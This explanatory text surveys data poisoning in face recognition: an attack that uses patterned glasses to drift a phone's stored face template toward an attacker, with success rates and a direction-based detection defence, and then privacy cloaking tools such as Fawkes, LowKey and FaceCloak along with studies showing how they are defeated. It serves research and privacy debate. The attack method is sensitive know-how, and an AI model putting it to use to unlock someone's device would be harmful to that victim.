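*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes how an attacker could use these updates. On the line from the morph example, Maria is at 0 and Elena is at 10. If Maria's phone accepts anything within 6 units, Elena can put on patterned glasses that move her to 5, and the phone will accept and store the picture. If the phone compares each visitor with the nearest stored picture, Elena can then unlock it without the glasses, because her face is 5 units from the picture with the glasses.

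If the phone compares visitors with the average of its stored pictures, and it starts with ten pictures of Maria, one new picture moves the average by only about half a unit. Elena would need to add ten pictures, each as far from the average as the phone allows, to bring the average within 6 units of her own face.

The researchers used software to add glasses to the attackers' photographs for 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims. They knew the network and the update rule but had only one photograph of each victim, which the system had not stored. An attack succeeded if the system then accepted at least half of the attacker's photographs without glasses.

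| FaceNet compares the visitor with | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average stored picture | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| The nearest stored picture | 40% | 93% | 95% |

Across the networks and comparison methods, more than 70% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts. When the attackers designed the glasses on a different network, about 15% succeeded, mostly because the system never accepted their first disguise. The victim could still log in almost as easily as before, so nothing would seem wrong. The researchers did not test a real phone, and a real attacker would need repeated access to the device and a new pair of glasses for each step.

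Lovisotto and colleagues also propose detecting the attack by measuring the angle between successive updates and rejecting those that point in nearly the same direction. Poisoned pictures all shift the stored face towards the attacker, while most legitimate changes vary in direction. The method caught more than 99% of attacks by the time the second poisoned picture was submitted. With FaceNet, it also wrongly flagged about 8% of legitimate updates, and 14% when users had put on glasses, which shift the embedding in a consistent direction. Asking for a PIN before each update, as Windows Hello does, is simpler but less convenient.

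### Altering photographs before posting them

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, turned poisoning into a privacy tool. Companies such as Clearview AI had collected billions of photographs from the web to build search systems. The Fawkes program changes a person's photographs slightly before they post them. For a photograph x, it looks for a small change δ that minimises

distance( Φ(x + δ), Φ(y) )

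where Φ turns a photograph into its embedding and y is a picture of someone who looks very different. A limit on visible change keeps the photograph looking normal to people. The company then stores an embedding far from the person's real face, so a street camera's picture of them should not match it.

Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, and every time against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They acknowledged that people cannot control pictures posted by friends, employers or the press. If a street picture scores 0.10 against a person's altered photographs but 0.80 against one unaltered photograph, a search will still find the person.

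Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that tools for poisoning photographs cannot work in the long run. People alter a picture once, before posting it, but a face recognition company can keep the picture and try new models on it for years. Better alterations to later photographs do not help if the company already has a model that can recognize the person in the earlier ones.

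Researchers tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on pictures of 530 celebrities. The original Fawkes clearly worked only against the model its makers had designed it for. An updated version defeated one model completely but failed against the newer MagFace and against a version of OpenAI's CLIP, a general vision model, that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey defeated MagFace but failed against CLIP. When half of a person's photographs were altered with the old Fawkes and half with the new one, the model that the new version had defeated misidentified the person only 6% of the time.

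MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update, so these results are better evidence that alterations fail on unfamiliar models than that they lose their effect over time. A separate object recognition experiment supports the second claim more directly. Alterations designed against leading models from around 2015 fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

A company can counter the public tool immediately by running it on photographs it already has, then training a network to give the altered and original versions similar embeddings. After this training, people who had used the tools were no harder to recognise than anyone else. Another network detected altered photographs with 99.8% precision, so using the tool could draw attention. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legal protection instead. Their tests used a small, tidy collection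 with one protected person at a time, which makes recognition easier than in a database of billions.

*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) presents another such tool, FaceCloak, which needs only one photograph of a person. Its developers tested it on six recognition models, and how well its alterations survive blurring, compression and noise depends on the model. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues describe altering pictures after they are taken as the most widely used way to hide identity, but also the most vulnerable to re-identification.

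Similar tools try to stop image generators from copying or editing a person's face. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) reports that common changes to an image can also make this protection ineffective. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026), pictures protected by the tool PhotoGuard scored 0.17 on a measure where lower scores mean better protection, compared with 0.41 for unprotected pictures. After JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded pictures, the protected pictures also scored 0.41. The study's new method kept most of its effect, scoring 0.07 before compression and 0.12 after, but its training accounted for such changes.
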